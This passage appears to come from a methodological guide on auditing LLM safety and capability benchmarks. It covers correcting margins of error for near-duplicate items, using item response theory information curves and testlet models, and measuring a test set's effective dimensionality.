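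Suppose a model answers ten requests in five wordings each. It passes every wording of six requests, and four, three, two and one wordings of the other four, for 40 passes out of 50. A one-way analysis of variance, the method in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), starts with two quantities:

- Between groups: take the squared differences between each group's pass rate and the overall 80%, which add up to 0.80, multiply by the group size and divide by the number of groups less one. This gives 5 × 0.80 / 9 = 0.444.
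- Within groups: add up the squared differences between each answer and its own group's pass rate, which come to 4.0, and divide by the number of items less the number of groups. This gives 4.0 / 40 = 0.100.

The estimate is then

r = (between − within) / (between + (m − 1) × within) = 0.344 / 0.844 = 0.41.

The design effect is 2.63, so the 50 answers are worth 19 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error grows from 11 points to 18. For unequal groups, the auditor replaces m in this formula with (n − S/n)/(k − 1), where k is the number of groups.

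Although r and Q3 both measure agreement between items, they can differ widely. Q3 compares two items across many models, after subtracting what the trait levels and the items' difficulty predict. The intraclass correlation, r, uses one model's answers and subtracts only that model's average, so a group of equally hard items raises r even if it has no effect on Q3. For example, if every model in a panel refuses all twenty wordings of a blunt request, Q3 cannot be calculated for those items because the answers don't vary. But if one of those models passes 60% of the other items, its twenty passes in this group are a clear sign of clustering. Calculating the margin of error requires r, because another sample might have included an easier or harder request in place of the blunt one.

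Differences in item difficulty can account for much of r. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) analysed the results of 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The median correlation between tasks from the same repository was 0.034, and it fell to 0.012 after adjusting for task difficulty. The correlation also varied between systems, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073. A set's effective sample size therefore depends on the model being tested, and an auditor should compute it separately for each model.

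Items from one template are much more alike than tasks from one repository. Qiu found r = 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which fills templates of school mathematics problems with new names and numbers, though that figure comes from only one small model. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its r was between 0.87 and 0.91 for all 30 models, so the 45 questions on a rule are worth about 1.1 independent questions. The whole benchmark is worth roughly 130, which widens the margin of error from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. Translations of the same question are less alike than items from one template, with an r of about 0.28 when calculated from the standard errors that Miller gives for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages.

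Comparable figures for safety prompts are scarce. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from frontier developers and found that none describes the dependence between prompts. Safety items from one template are probably closer to the mathematics templates than to the repositories, but this guess is untested.

### Which groups to use

A high r does not prove that the items in a group are repeats. Qiu tried the method on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no record of shared sources, and got an estimate of 0.40 when grouping the problems by subject and difficulty level. When each test draw took all the problems from a random selection of these groups, the correction raised the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score from 58% to 95%. But when every draw had the same mix of subjects and levels, uncorrected intervals already contained it 99% of the time. Any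 grouping that explains some of the variance will produce a positive r, whether or not the grouping matters for the margin of error.

The groups that matter are those that would change if someone built the set again. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper, describes this as clustering on the "unit of randomization". For example, a developer might fix a list of ten harm categories and write new templates for each. The templates are then the groups, because a rebuilt set would have different templates but the same categories. If the developer wants to draw conclusions about harms outside the ten categories, the categories become groups too, and ten groups are very few.

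Grouping items usually increases the standard error only slightly when few of them repeat. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applied the correction to votes from Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. Few prompts there occur more than once, and the correction did not change the median standard error.

### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

An auditor can also calculate the margin without estimating r. Miller brought clustered standard errors into language-model evaluation in 2024, and the pairwise sum from that paper has a shorter form. For each group, add up the differences between its scores and the overall average. Then square these group totals, add them, take the square root and divide by n:

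SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over groups of (Σ over the group's items of (score − average))² ].

In the example with ten requests, the group totals are 1 for the six requests the model always passed, and 0, −1, −2 and −3 for the others. The squares add up to 20, so the standard error is √20 / 50, or 8.9 points. The design effect gives 9.2 points, and the formula for independent items gives 5.7.

The clustered formula lets each group have its own degree of repetition. A mixed-effects model treats each group's shift from the average as a random draw, usually with the same variance for all groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* points out that using a single variance is only an approximation when the items in some groups are near-copies and those in others are loosely related.

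The bootstrap over groups gets the margin by simulation. The analyst draws k groups at random from the k in the set, with replacement, keeps all the items of each group drawn, and computes the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests whether misleading text leads models astray, did this 10,000 times with 489 groups. If w is the number of times an item's group came up in one repetition, the rate for that repetition is

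(sum of w × score) / (sum of w).

The denominator matters because the number of items varies between draws when groups differ in size. Analysts who don't want to write the code themselves can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that resamples whole groups.

### Too few groups

Both methods use the groups in the set to estimate how much groups vary, so they need many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an econometrics rule of thumb of about 50. Qiu's experiment on GSM-Symbolic shows how well the intervals perform with fewer. Each test had 100 problems, but the number of templates they were spread over varied. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score.

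| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval | Bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With 40 programming tasks from two repositories, the bootstrap interval contained the true score 53% of the time. It never did with a single repository, because there was nothing to resample.

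Qiu corrects for this by estimating r from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests, and 94% to 95% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, where r came from other systems' results on the same 500 tasks. If an evaluator estimates r from a pilot on separate items, those items should not share templates or seed questions with the test. Qiu also warns that r differs between systems, so a value estimated from other systems may not suit a particular model.

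The textbook formula underestimated how much the standard deviation would grow between the first and last rows, predicting a factor of 2.8 when a test on separate questions gave 3.5. The test with one problem per template used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.5.

A set can have many groups but too few large ones for the clustered formula to be reliable. The hypothetical phishing set from the first section has 81 groups, but only one has more than one item. Under the clustered formula, its 100 items are worth 51 independent items for model A and 15 for model B, while the design effect with r = 1 gives 21 for both. The clustered figures differ because they depend on how far each model's score on the one group of twenty happened to fall from its average. For a set like this, the design effect with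 a plausible r is more trustworthy than the clustered formula.

Hierarchical models are the main alternative for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with a known true score, and found that ordinary and clustered intervals both missed it too often when there were few items. They got better results from a Bayesian model that gives each group its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) around the overall rate. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, extend the idea to several levels at once, with repeated answers inside items, items inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. Estimates for groups with little data also use data from the other groups, which keeps them stable with fewer than 20 data points. However, the analyst has to choose prior distributions and check that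 the fit has converged, and with very few groups the priors will affect the result.

### When almost every item is a pass

Rare failures can make the margin of error unreliable, and adding more groups may not fix this. If a model passes every item, every deviation from the average is zero, so the clustered formula and the bootstrap both give a margin of zero. The bootstrap can also be unreliable when the failure rate is merely close to zero. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items to test whether the apparent context of a prompt affects harmful compliance. Although 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect, the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18 because a few resamples with hardly any variation in harmful answers produced erratic standard errors.

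Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the usual formula for a clean result, and recommends the beta-binomial model instead. That model has the same group-specific pass rates as the model of Bowyer and colleagues. The difference shows in a hypothetical set of 50 requests, each in ten wordings, with a true failure rate of 1% and an r of 0.5.

| Method | Chance of no failures in 500 answers |
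|---|---|
| 500 independent items | 0.7% |
| 91 independent items (the effective sample size) | 40% |
| Beta-binomial model | 23% |

In the beta-binomial model, a request passes in all ten wordings with probability 0.971, so the chance that all 50 requests do so is 0.971^50, or about 23%. A result with no failures is therefore much weaker evidence than 500 independent items would provide, but stronger than 91 would. The figure of 91 applies to the precision of the average, not to the chance of seeing no failures.

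### Repeated answers and repeated verdicts

Evaluators also sample several answers to the same prompt, or have a judge model mark the same answer several times. The formula m / (1 + (m − 1)r) applies in each case, but with a different r.

For repeated answers, r measures how consistently a model responds to the same prompt. Miller considers a case where pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Here r = 1/3, so repeated answers to one item are worth at most three single answers to independent items. If a model always refuses some prompts and never refuses the rest, r is 1 and a second answer adds nothing. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits beta-binomial models to data in which one system attempts each item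 several times.

For repeated verdicts, r measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on one answer, whether or not that verdict is right. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether answers matched a reference, ten times per answer. They computed r separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that real differences between the two would not inflate it. On the benchmark's balanced half, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, which makes ten verdicts worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. When a statistical model treated the verdicts as independent, none of its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the rate computed from human labels, across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset.

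Adding a new request is usually the best use of a limited budget. A new wording of an existing request adds less information, a new answer to the same wording adds less still, and a new verdict on the same answer adds the least, because only the judge's randomness varies. Suppose an evaluator has 40 requests, each with five wordings, five answers per wording and three verdicts per answer. That makes 3,000 verdicts but only 40 independent groups. Clustering by request also handles the repeated wordings, answers and verdicts, because the formula allows any pattern of correlation within a group. But it can't detect a mistake that the judge makes everywhere. That requires human labels, and the UK's AI Security Institute has proposed Bayesian models that estimate the judge's reliability and the tested models' scores together.

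### Averaging over items or over groups

The plain average over items estimates the pass rate on another set made in the same way, with the same uneven group sizes. Averaging within each group and then across groups estimates the pass rate on a randomly chosen request in one of its wordings. The two estimates agree, apart from chance, if group size is unrelated to how models perform.

Weighting groups equally, instead of items, often changes the score. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu drew repositories with equal probability, and the average score was 3 to 4 points below the average over all 500 tasks. In *FUSE*, a hypothetical model that passed 40% of the protocol queries, whatever the group size, and 80% of the rest would score 67% with items weighted equally and 73% with groups weighted equally.

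The reason the groups differ in size is a better guide than precision for choosing between the item average and the group average, because the two estimate different things. With the group sizes in *FUSE*, the group average is more precise once r exceeds about 0.13, but that doesn't help an evaluator who wants the item average. If the developer wrote more wordings of a request because people make it more often or because it is more dangerous, the item average preserves that weighting. The group average is easier to defend if the sizes reflect how many options someone listed for a template's blanks.

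The auditor has to calculate the margin for the same average the report uses. For a group average, the auditor treats each group's average as one observation and applies the ordinary standard error to those k values. Hierarchical models need more care because fitting the model also determines how much each group counts. In the simplest kind, a group of m items gets a weight of about m / (1 + (m − 1)r) in the overall rate. With r = 0.5, the group of twelve in *FUSE* would count 1.8 times as much as a single query, whereas it counts 12 times as much in the item average and the same as a single query in the group average.

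## Measuring how much the items tell about models at each level of safety

An effective sample size describes the precision of an average score, but the same set can measure some models well and others badly. If nearly every model refuses a blunt request for a phishing email, that request can identify an unusually lax model, but it can't show which of two strict models is stricter. IRT measures this with test information, the precision with which a set estimates a model's trait level, calculated separately for each level.

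### Information from one item

An answer is informative if it moves the estimate of the trait level θ. Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of the answer is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P), where P is the pass probability. In the two-parameter model, P rises with θ at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope of the log-likelihood works out to

a(x − P).

A pass pushes the estimate up by a(1 − P) and a failure pushes it down by aP. At the model's true trait level these pushes average zero, and their variance is the item information:

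I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The easy item (a = 1, b = −1) and the hard item (a = 2, b = 1) from the first section give these values:

| Trait level θ | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Each item is most informative at its own difficulty, where the outcome is least certain. The information there is a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination. Doubling a quadruples this peak but also narrows it.

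If the answers are independent given θ, their variances add, so the test information is the sum of a²P(1 − P) over all items. The standard error of the estimated trait level is

SE = 1 / √(test information).

The standard error is in the units of θ, which analysts usually scale so that trait levels have a standard deviation of about 1 across models. On that scale, a standard error of 0.1 is very good, and a standard error of 1 means the test provides little information about a model's trait level.

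### A set that nearly every model passes

Suppose a set has 500 independent items, all with a = 1.5 and b = −2. An average model, at θ = 0, passes 95% of them.

| Trait level θ | Expected failures | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 250 | 281 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 24 | 51 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.27 |

The set measures the least safe models about twenty times as precisely as the safest. When P is close to 1, the information is roughly a² times the expected number of failures, so a model that almost never fails provides almost no information. A model at θ = 3 gets a perfect score about three times in four, and most models above it would also get a perfect score. The standard errors in the last two rows are doubtful because the formula is a large-sample approximation and a perfect score has no finite maximum-likelihood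 estimate.

Adding more easy items raises the information at θ = 2 only slowly. Each one contributes 0.0056, while an item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 2 contributes 0.56, as much as a hundred easy ones.

### How near-duplicates distort the curve

Summing the information from near-duplicate items counts the same evidence several times, as does using the textbook standard error for an average. Near-duplicates can also distort the discrimination estimates that go into the sum.

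Suppose a set consists of rewordings of one phishing request, and a model's strictness about phishing differs from its general strictness θ by an amount γ (gamma). The answers depend only on θ + γ, so the software treats that sum as the trait. If θ has variance 1 and γ has variance 0.64, the sum has variance 1.64. Rescaling it to variance 1 multiplies every discrimination by √1.64, so a true discrimination of 1.5 is estimated as 1.92. Each item's peak information rises by 64%, but that information is about θ + γ rather than θ.

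This inflation depends on the group's share of the set. If the set has only a few rewordings among hundreds of varied requests, the other items determine θ and the phishing-specific part acts as noise, which lowers the fitted discrimination (to about 1.2 in this example). Inflation is therefore a risk mainly when a few large groups dominate a set, or when many groups share a device such as a fictional frame.

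Inflated discrimination also changes the estimated trait levels, because the two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) show a clear effect of this weighting in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. On questions about government and politics from the knowledge test MMLU, models with similar average scores fell into several bands with different trait levels, and models derived from Mistral made up most of the upper band. The bands nearly merged when Takayama and Shimizu weighted the average scores by discrimination. Rewordings with inflated discrimination would also get extra weight this way, in addition to the weight they get from their number.

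### The testlet model

The usual remedy is to put γ into the model. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing*, credit testlet response theory to a 1999 paper by Bradlow, Wainer and Wang, which added a random effect for whatever the items of a testlet share. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model i passes item j in group g is

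P = logistic(a_j(θ_i + γ_ig − b_j)), where γ_ig is normal with mean 0 and variance v.

Each model has its own γ for each group, which measures how much stricter or laxer the model is on that group than in general. Its variance, v, measures how strong the repetition is. If v is 0, the items in a group share nothing beyond the trait, and the formula reduces to the ordinary model. If v is 0.64, the typical deviation is 0.8, nearly as large as the differences in general strictness between models.

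Wang, Berger and Burdick apply their model to data that resemble prompts generated from templates. Nearly 2,000 school pupils in Mississippi read articles from which software had removed words at random, and chose each missing word from four options. How well a pupil understood an article could affect all of their answers about it, so the model includes a random effect for each article test. It includes another for each day, because a pupil may be ill or tired. The variances of these effects can differ between pupils. A safety auditor might want to let them differ between language models, since a change of framing may affect some models much more than others.

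### The limit on what one group can tell

The answers to a group's items measure θ + γ, with an error variance of 1/I, where I is the ordinary sum of their information. To get from there to θ, the analyst has to allow for the unknown γ, which adds v. The total error variance is 1/I + v, and its reciprocal is the information about θ:

I / (1 + Iv).

As the number of copies grows, 1/I goes to zero but v stays the same, so the information approaches 1/v and can't exceed it. With unlimited rewordings of a phishing item, we would know exactly how strict a model is about phishing, but our estimate of its general strictness would still have a variance of v.

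For a model at θ = b, each copy with a = 1.5 has an ordinary information of 1.5² × 0.25 ≈ 0.56. With v = 0.64, the limit is 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56.

| Copies | Information if independent | Standard error | Information with v = 0.64 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.41 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 56 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 0.81 |

Ten copies of an item appear to measure the trait level with a standard error of 0.42, but the true standard error is 0.90. The ten copies provide about as much information as three single items (1.2/0.41), and the next ninety copies together add less than one more item's worth. If the software has also inflated the discrimination to 1.92, it will report a standard error of 0.33.

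The approximation treats I as constant, although it changes with γ. Integrating numerically over γ gives an information of 1.13 for the ten copies and 0.34 for one. The formula's value is therefore slightly too high, but the ten copies still provide only as much information as 3.3 single items.

By the same design effect as before, m copies carry m / (1 + (m − 1)r) times the information of one, where r = iv / (1 + iv) and i is the ordinary information of one copy. Here r is 0.26. The information lost to repetition depends on θ, because i does. Suppose the 500 easy items in the earlier table came in 50 groups of ten, each with v = 0.64. If a model's deviations on different groups are unrelated, the whole set's information is the sum of I / (1 + Iv) over the groups, where I is a group's ordinary information. At θ = −2 repetition reduces the total from 281 to 61, which roughly doubles the standard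 error. At θ = 2 the total falls only from 2.8 to 2.7. Repetition therefore lowers the peak of the information curve but hardly affects the tail, where the set had little information to lose. An auditor who wants to measure very safe models will gain more from adding difficult items than from removing duplicates.

### The bifactor alternative

The testlet model assumes that an item responds to the group's deviation exactly as strongly as it responds to the trait. The bifactor model drops this assumption and gives each item a separate slope for each:

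P = logistic(a_jθ_i + c_jγ_ig − d_j),

where γ now has variance 1 and d_j sets the item's difficulty. The testlet model is the special case in which c_j = a_j√v for every item in the group.

The extra slopes are useful when the items in a group are only loosely related. If twenty requests share a role-play story, the story may strongly affect the answers to some and hardly affect the answers to others, so a single v would fit neither kind well. If the ratio of c_j to a_j varies within a group, we can use the answers to partly separate the trait from the deviation, and the limit of 1/v no longer applies. For rewordings of one request, the ratio should be nearly constant, so the testlet model is the natural choice.

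The bifactor model is also harder to estimate. It adds a parameter for every item, while the testlet model adds one for every group, or one in total if all groups share the same v. A group of two items can't determine both c values, because the extra agreement between the items depends only on the product of those values. Few safety panels are large enough to fit the bifactor model, except perhaps to a few large groups.

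### How reliable are the estimates for safety items?

An information curve is calculated from the square of each item's discrimination, so its accuracy depends on how well those discriminations are estimated. The best evidence for safety sets comes from the 192-model response matrix of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. They collected one answer from each model to each item in eight sets, at temperature zero (a setting that minimises randomness), and scored it with the method its set prescribes. After they removed items that went unanswered or on which all models got the same result, 5,067 of the original 5,255 items remained.

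Ordinary maximum likelihood was unstable at this size. If every model above some trait level passes an item and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added priors, which pull extreme estimates towards plausible values.

To test the priors, they split the models into two random halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten splits. The last two columns below are a new calculation. They give the square of the retained share, which is roughly the fraction of the predicted peak information that would remain.

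| Set | Discrimination retained, no priors | Discrimination retained, with priors | Information retained, no priors | Information retained, with priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% | 8% | 46% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% | 14% | 58% |

Some loss is inevitable, because the highest of several hundred noisy estimates will mostly be ones that errors pushed upward. Without priors, though, the items that look most informative keep only about a tenth of their apparent information, and even with priors they keep only about half. Estimates from all the models should do better, because these used only half of the panel at a time.

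The split-half test can't detect inflation from near-duplicates. Both halves of the panel answer the same items, so a cluster of similar requests that dominates the trait will do so in both fits, and the inflated discriminations will look stable. AdvBench is the clearest concern, since Golchin and Wetter found near-duplicates for most of its prompts. A stronger test would also split the items, keeping each group of similar items together. If items have much lower discriminations when the trait level is estimated only from other groups, the original values were inflated.

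Scoring can also affect the curve. HarmBench was the only benchmark where a statistical model with a minimum pass probability fit better by one measure, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient judging of some items might explain this. If lenient judging sometimes lets even very lax models pass, the ordinary formula will overstate how much the set reveals about them.

### Does the information support a spread at the ceiling?

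IRT is appealing when many models have raw scores close to 100%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety sets, including Anthropic Red Team, which contains 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people. Of the 77 models with results on this set, 67 scored above 0.95, yet their estimated trait levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT still distinguishes models when raw scores saturate, noting that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units in estimated trait level.

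The origin and unit of an IRT scale are a matter of convention, and here they come from the priors on the traits and the items. A gap of five units doesn't mean five standard deviations among the models tested. The prior for the trait was a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which would put only 12% of models above 1.19, but at least 87% of this panel was above it.

The two ends of the range differ, with 43 failures at a score of 0.957 and one at 0.999. If the answers are independent, that gap is about 6.5 standard errors, and it would still be nearly three if the items came in groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.5. But this comparison uses only the raw scores. The trait scale widens the gap without adding much evidence, and it ranks the models almost the same way as the raw scores do, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every set.

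Whether the order within the 67 models means anything depends on the standard errors. Spagliardi and colleagues give the formula, which adds 1 to the test information for the prior, but no values for these models. Their estimation equations allow a rough calculation. At the estimated trait level,

θ = sum of a(x − P) over all items.

Suppose that every item has a discrimination of 1 and that the model at 6.06 is the one with a single failure. The right-hand side is then the expected number of failures minus the actual number, so the fitted model must predict about seven failures, when only one occurred. The information from the items is also about 7, and the prior adds 1, so the standard error is 1/√8, or about 0.35.

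Even that figure is too optimistic. The prior pulls the estimate down towards zero, to a point where seven failures are expected. Without the prior, the estimate would rise until the expected number of failures fell to one, where the information and the standard error would both be about 1. A second failure would then lower the estimate by about 0.7. The exact position of the safest models therefore depends heavily on the prior and on single answers.

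At the lower end of the range, where a model has 43 failures, the same assumptions give a standard error of about 0.15. The 67 models are on average 0.07 apart, so the data can separate the bottom of this range from the top but can't rank neighbouring models anywhere within it. Higher discriminations would shrink the standard errors, and near-duplicate dialogues would enlarge them.

Results also vary between repeat runs. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models again, a median of 2.8% of the results changed on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. Results for a model that nearly always passes should change less, but rerunning the test could easily produce a difference of one or two failures in 1,000.

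Predicted pass rates can closely match observed ones even if the fine ranking of models is unreliable. On Anthropic Red Team, the typical error was under one percentage point per item, but it was measured on the same data used for the fit, and it averages over all models. A direct test would split the dialogues into two halves, without dividing any group, and estimate the 67 trait levels from each half. If the halves order the models differently, the fine ranking is noise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues take a related approach to 40-item tests, estimating the smallest reliable gap from how often the test confuses pairs of models in the panel.

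### Few models and many items

Human tests usually have thousands of respondents and a few dozen questions, while safety evaluations usually have thousands of items and a few dozen models. For SafetyBench, a multiple-choice set, Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models and 11,435 items. Fitting the two-parameter model therefore means estimating nearly 23,000 item parameters with 29 answers per item. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, cites simulations by Jiang and colleagues in which 30 respondents were too few to recover item parameters well.

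Adding items doesn't make up for having too few models. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, errors in estimated discrimination and difficulty fell with the square root of the number of models, while errors in estimated trait levels fell with the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in an item's discrimination therefore takes four times as many models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly makes its result less noisy but doesn't increase the number of models.

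In the same simulations, some respondents gave only right or wrong answers, while others gave the probability they assigned to the correct option. Starting from 100 respondents who gave only right or wrong answers, adding 50 who gave probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 who did not. This result depends on the simulations' assumption that both kinds of answer reflect the same pass probability. The method suits multiple-choice safety sets best, because an open-ended refusal has no single option to assign a probability to. Even for multiple-choice sets, these probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

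Near-duplicates can also keep the software from converging. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tried *mirt*, a widely used R package, on six capability sets with results from 2,211 models, and it failed to converge on four. They explain that the calculation can break down when nearly every respondent gives the same answer to an item, or when two items have almost identical columns of answers. Safety sets often have both features. The experiment did not isolate the cause of the failures on the real sets, so it is unclear whether near-duplicates were responsible.

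The Python package *py-irt* did not crash in their simulations, but it recovered the true parameters, particularly the discriminations, much less accurately than the other methods. Spagliardi and colleagues used this package with its default priors, which is another reason to treat their finest distinctions with caution. Qu and colleagues propose a faster algorithm that converged in every case. It still assumes one trait and local independence, so it would count ten copies of an item as ten separate items, without the crash that would show the analyst something is wrong with the data.

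Most of this work makes the same assumption. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), whose fitting procedure Spagliardi and colleagues adapted, states it explicitly. An auditor can still get a corrected curve from a small panel if the groups are already known from the wording. The panel is then needed only to estimate v, and all groups can share one value. If even that estimate is too uncertain, the auditor can draw the curve for several plausible values. For the ten copies, v = 0.25 gives a standard error of 0.65 and v = 1 gives 1.09, so 0.42 is far too small for any v in this range.

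An auditor can also estimate fewer item parameters. In the Mississippi reading program, the software generated fresh questions for each pupil, so nobody could estimate a question's difficulty from repeated use. Wang, Berger and Burdick treated the difficulties as random draws around a known average for the article the pupil read. An auditor could treat a template's fifty prompts similarly, estimating one average difficulty and one spread instead of fifty separate difficulties.

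Simulation can show whether a panel is large enough. Following the advice of Jiang and colleagues, *Model or Scaffold?* treats the fitted parameters as the truth, generates an artificial response matrix of the same size from them, fits the model again, and checks how well the second fit recovers those parameters. For a set with near-duplicates, the auditor should add a γ for each model and group when generating the answers, then fit the ordinary model without the γ terms. Because the true trait levels are known in the artificial data, the auditor can compare the actual errors with the reported standard errors and see how far the ordinary curve overstates the set's precision at each trait level.

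## Checking how many different behaviours the set measures

A set can give precise scores and still measure only one behaviour. To check its breadth, an auditor uses the response matrix to count the separate directions in which models differ. There is one direction if every item ranks the models in the same order, and there are at least two if a model's results on one kind of item don't help predict its results on another.

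### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao start by subtracting each item's pass rate from its results, so that only the differences between models remain. They then compute the spectrum of the centred matrix. This is a list of eigenvalues, each of which gives the variance along one direction, and the directions are uncorrelated with each other. If λ stands for an eigenvalue,

effective dimensionality = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

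The result is K when K directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of it.

A set of ten items, each standardised to a variance of 1, might contain five identical items and five that are unrelated to them and to each other. The identical items produce one eigenvalue of 5 and four of 0, while each unrelated item produces an eigenvalue of 1. The eigenvalues add up to 10 and their squares to 25 + 5 = 30, so the effective dimensionality is 100/30, or 3.3. Without the four surplus copies, it would be 6, the number of distinct items. The copies lower the value because they concentrate variance in one direction, and the formula gives less weight to directions with less variance.

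For standardised items there is a shortcut, because the squared eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squared correlations between all items. If q is the average squared correlation between two different items, n items have an effective dimensionality of

n / (1 + (n − 1)q).

This looks like the effective sample size of a group, with q in place of the intraclass correlation r. But r describes one model's answers, while q describes how items correlate across a panel of models. Squaring the correlations also removes their sign, so two negatively correlated items lower the value as much as two items with an equally strong positive correlation.

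Sha and Zhao centre the items but do not standardise them, which gives more weight to items on which the panel's results vary more. An item with a pass rate of 50% has about 13 times the variance of one with a pass rate of 98%. A dangerous behaviour that few models show will therefore hardly affect the result, even if the set tests it well.

### Chance, noise and the choice of models

Even unrelated items correlate a little by chance. With N models, their average squared correlation is about 1/N, so the shortcut gives a baseline of roughly TN/(T + N) for T items. Sha and Zhao derive the same baseline from random matrix theory. For 500 items, the baseline is 106 with 134 models but only 28 with 30 models, so a small panel of models can't reveal much breadth however varied the items are. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 items and 134 AI systems, had an effective dimensionality of 7.9.

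Pass/fail results raise the effective dimensionality. Suppose 500 items all measure one trait but correlate at only 0.4, because each answer is partly a matter of chance. Then q is 0.16 and the effective dimensionality is 6.2 rather than 1. When Sha and Zhao simulated pass/fail data with between one and twenty traits, the measure overestimated the number of traits by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors when there were few traits. They could roughly halve the values by using tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the tendencies behind two pass/fail results are related. The measure still ranked the simulated datasets in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.98), so it is better for comparing sets than for counting behaviours.

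Sha and Zhao found one of their highest values, about 29, for a version of the programming test BigCodeBench with results from 153 models. Only eight of its directions were larger than in shuffled data, and only one or two of those reappeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves.

The value also depends on which models are in the panel. With ten models instead of 153, the value for BigCodeBench fell from 29 to 7. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) reports a value of 1.78 for the six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard using all 4,576 models, and 3.94 using the top 10%. When a panel ranges from very weak to very strong models, they differ mostly in general capability, which hides their other differences. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models that process images as well as text. Different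 categories of the MMBench benchmark ranked the 50 weakest models much more consistently than the 50 strongest.

Stronger models don't consistently give higher values, though. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by score and computed the value for 500 neighbouring models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 at the top.

Adding models without safety training makes results on easy items vary, which helps auditors find near-duplicates. But those models would probably fail most items that the others pass, and that contrast would become one very large direction of variation in the results. An auditor who wants to know whether the set distinguishes between current models with safety training should leave those without it out of this check.

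### Category labels and leaderboard scores

Sha and Zhao applied the measure to 22 benchmarks, none of them a safety set. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality of only 1.5. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but 100 of its tasks that used one software library had an effective dimensionality of about 18. Spreading the 100 tasks over seven libraries raised it only to about 19, while choosing the 100 tasks with the most similar results lowered it to about 10. A long list of harm categories is therefore weak evidence that a safety set is broad.

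The six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard have an effective dimensionality of 1.7, meaning they act like 1.7 independent scores. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other score.

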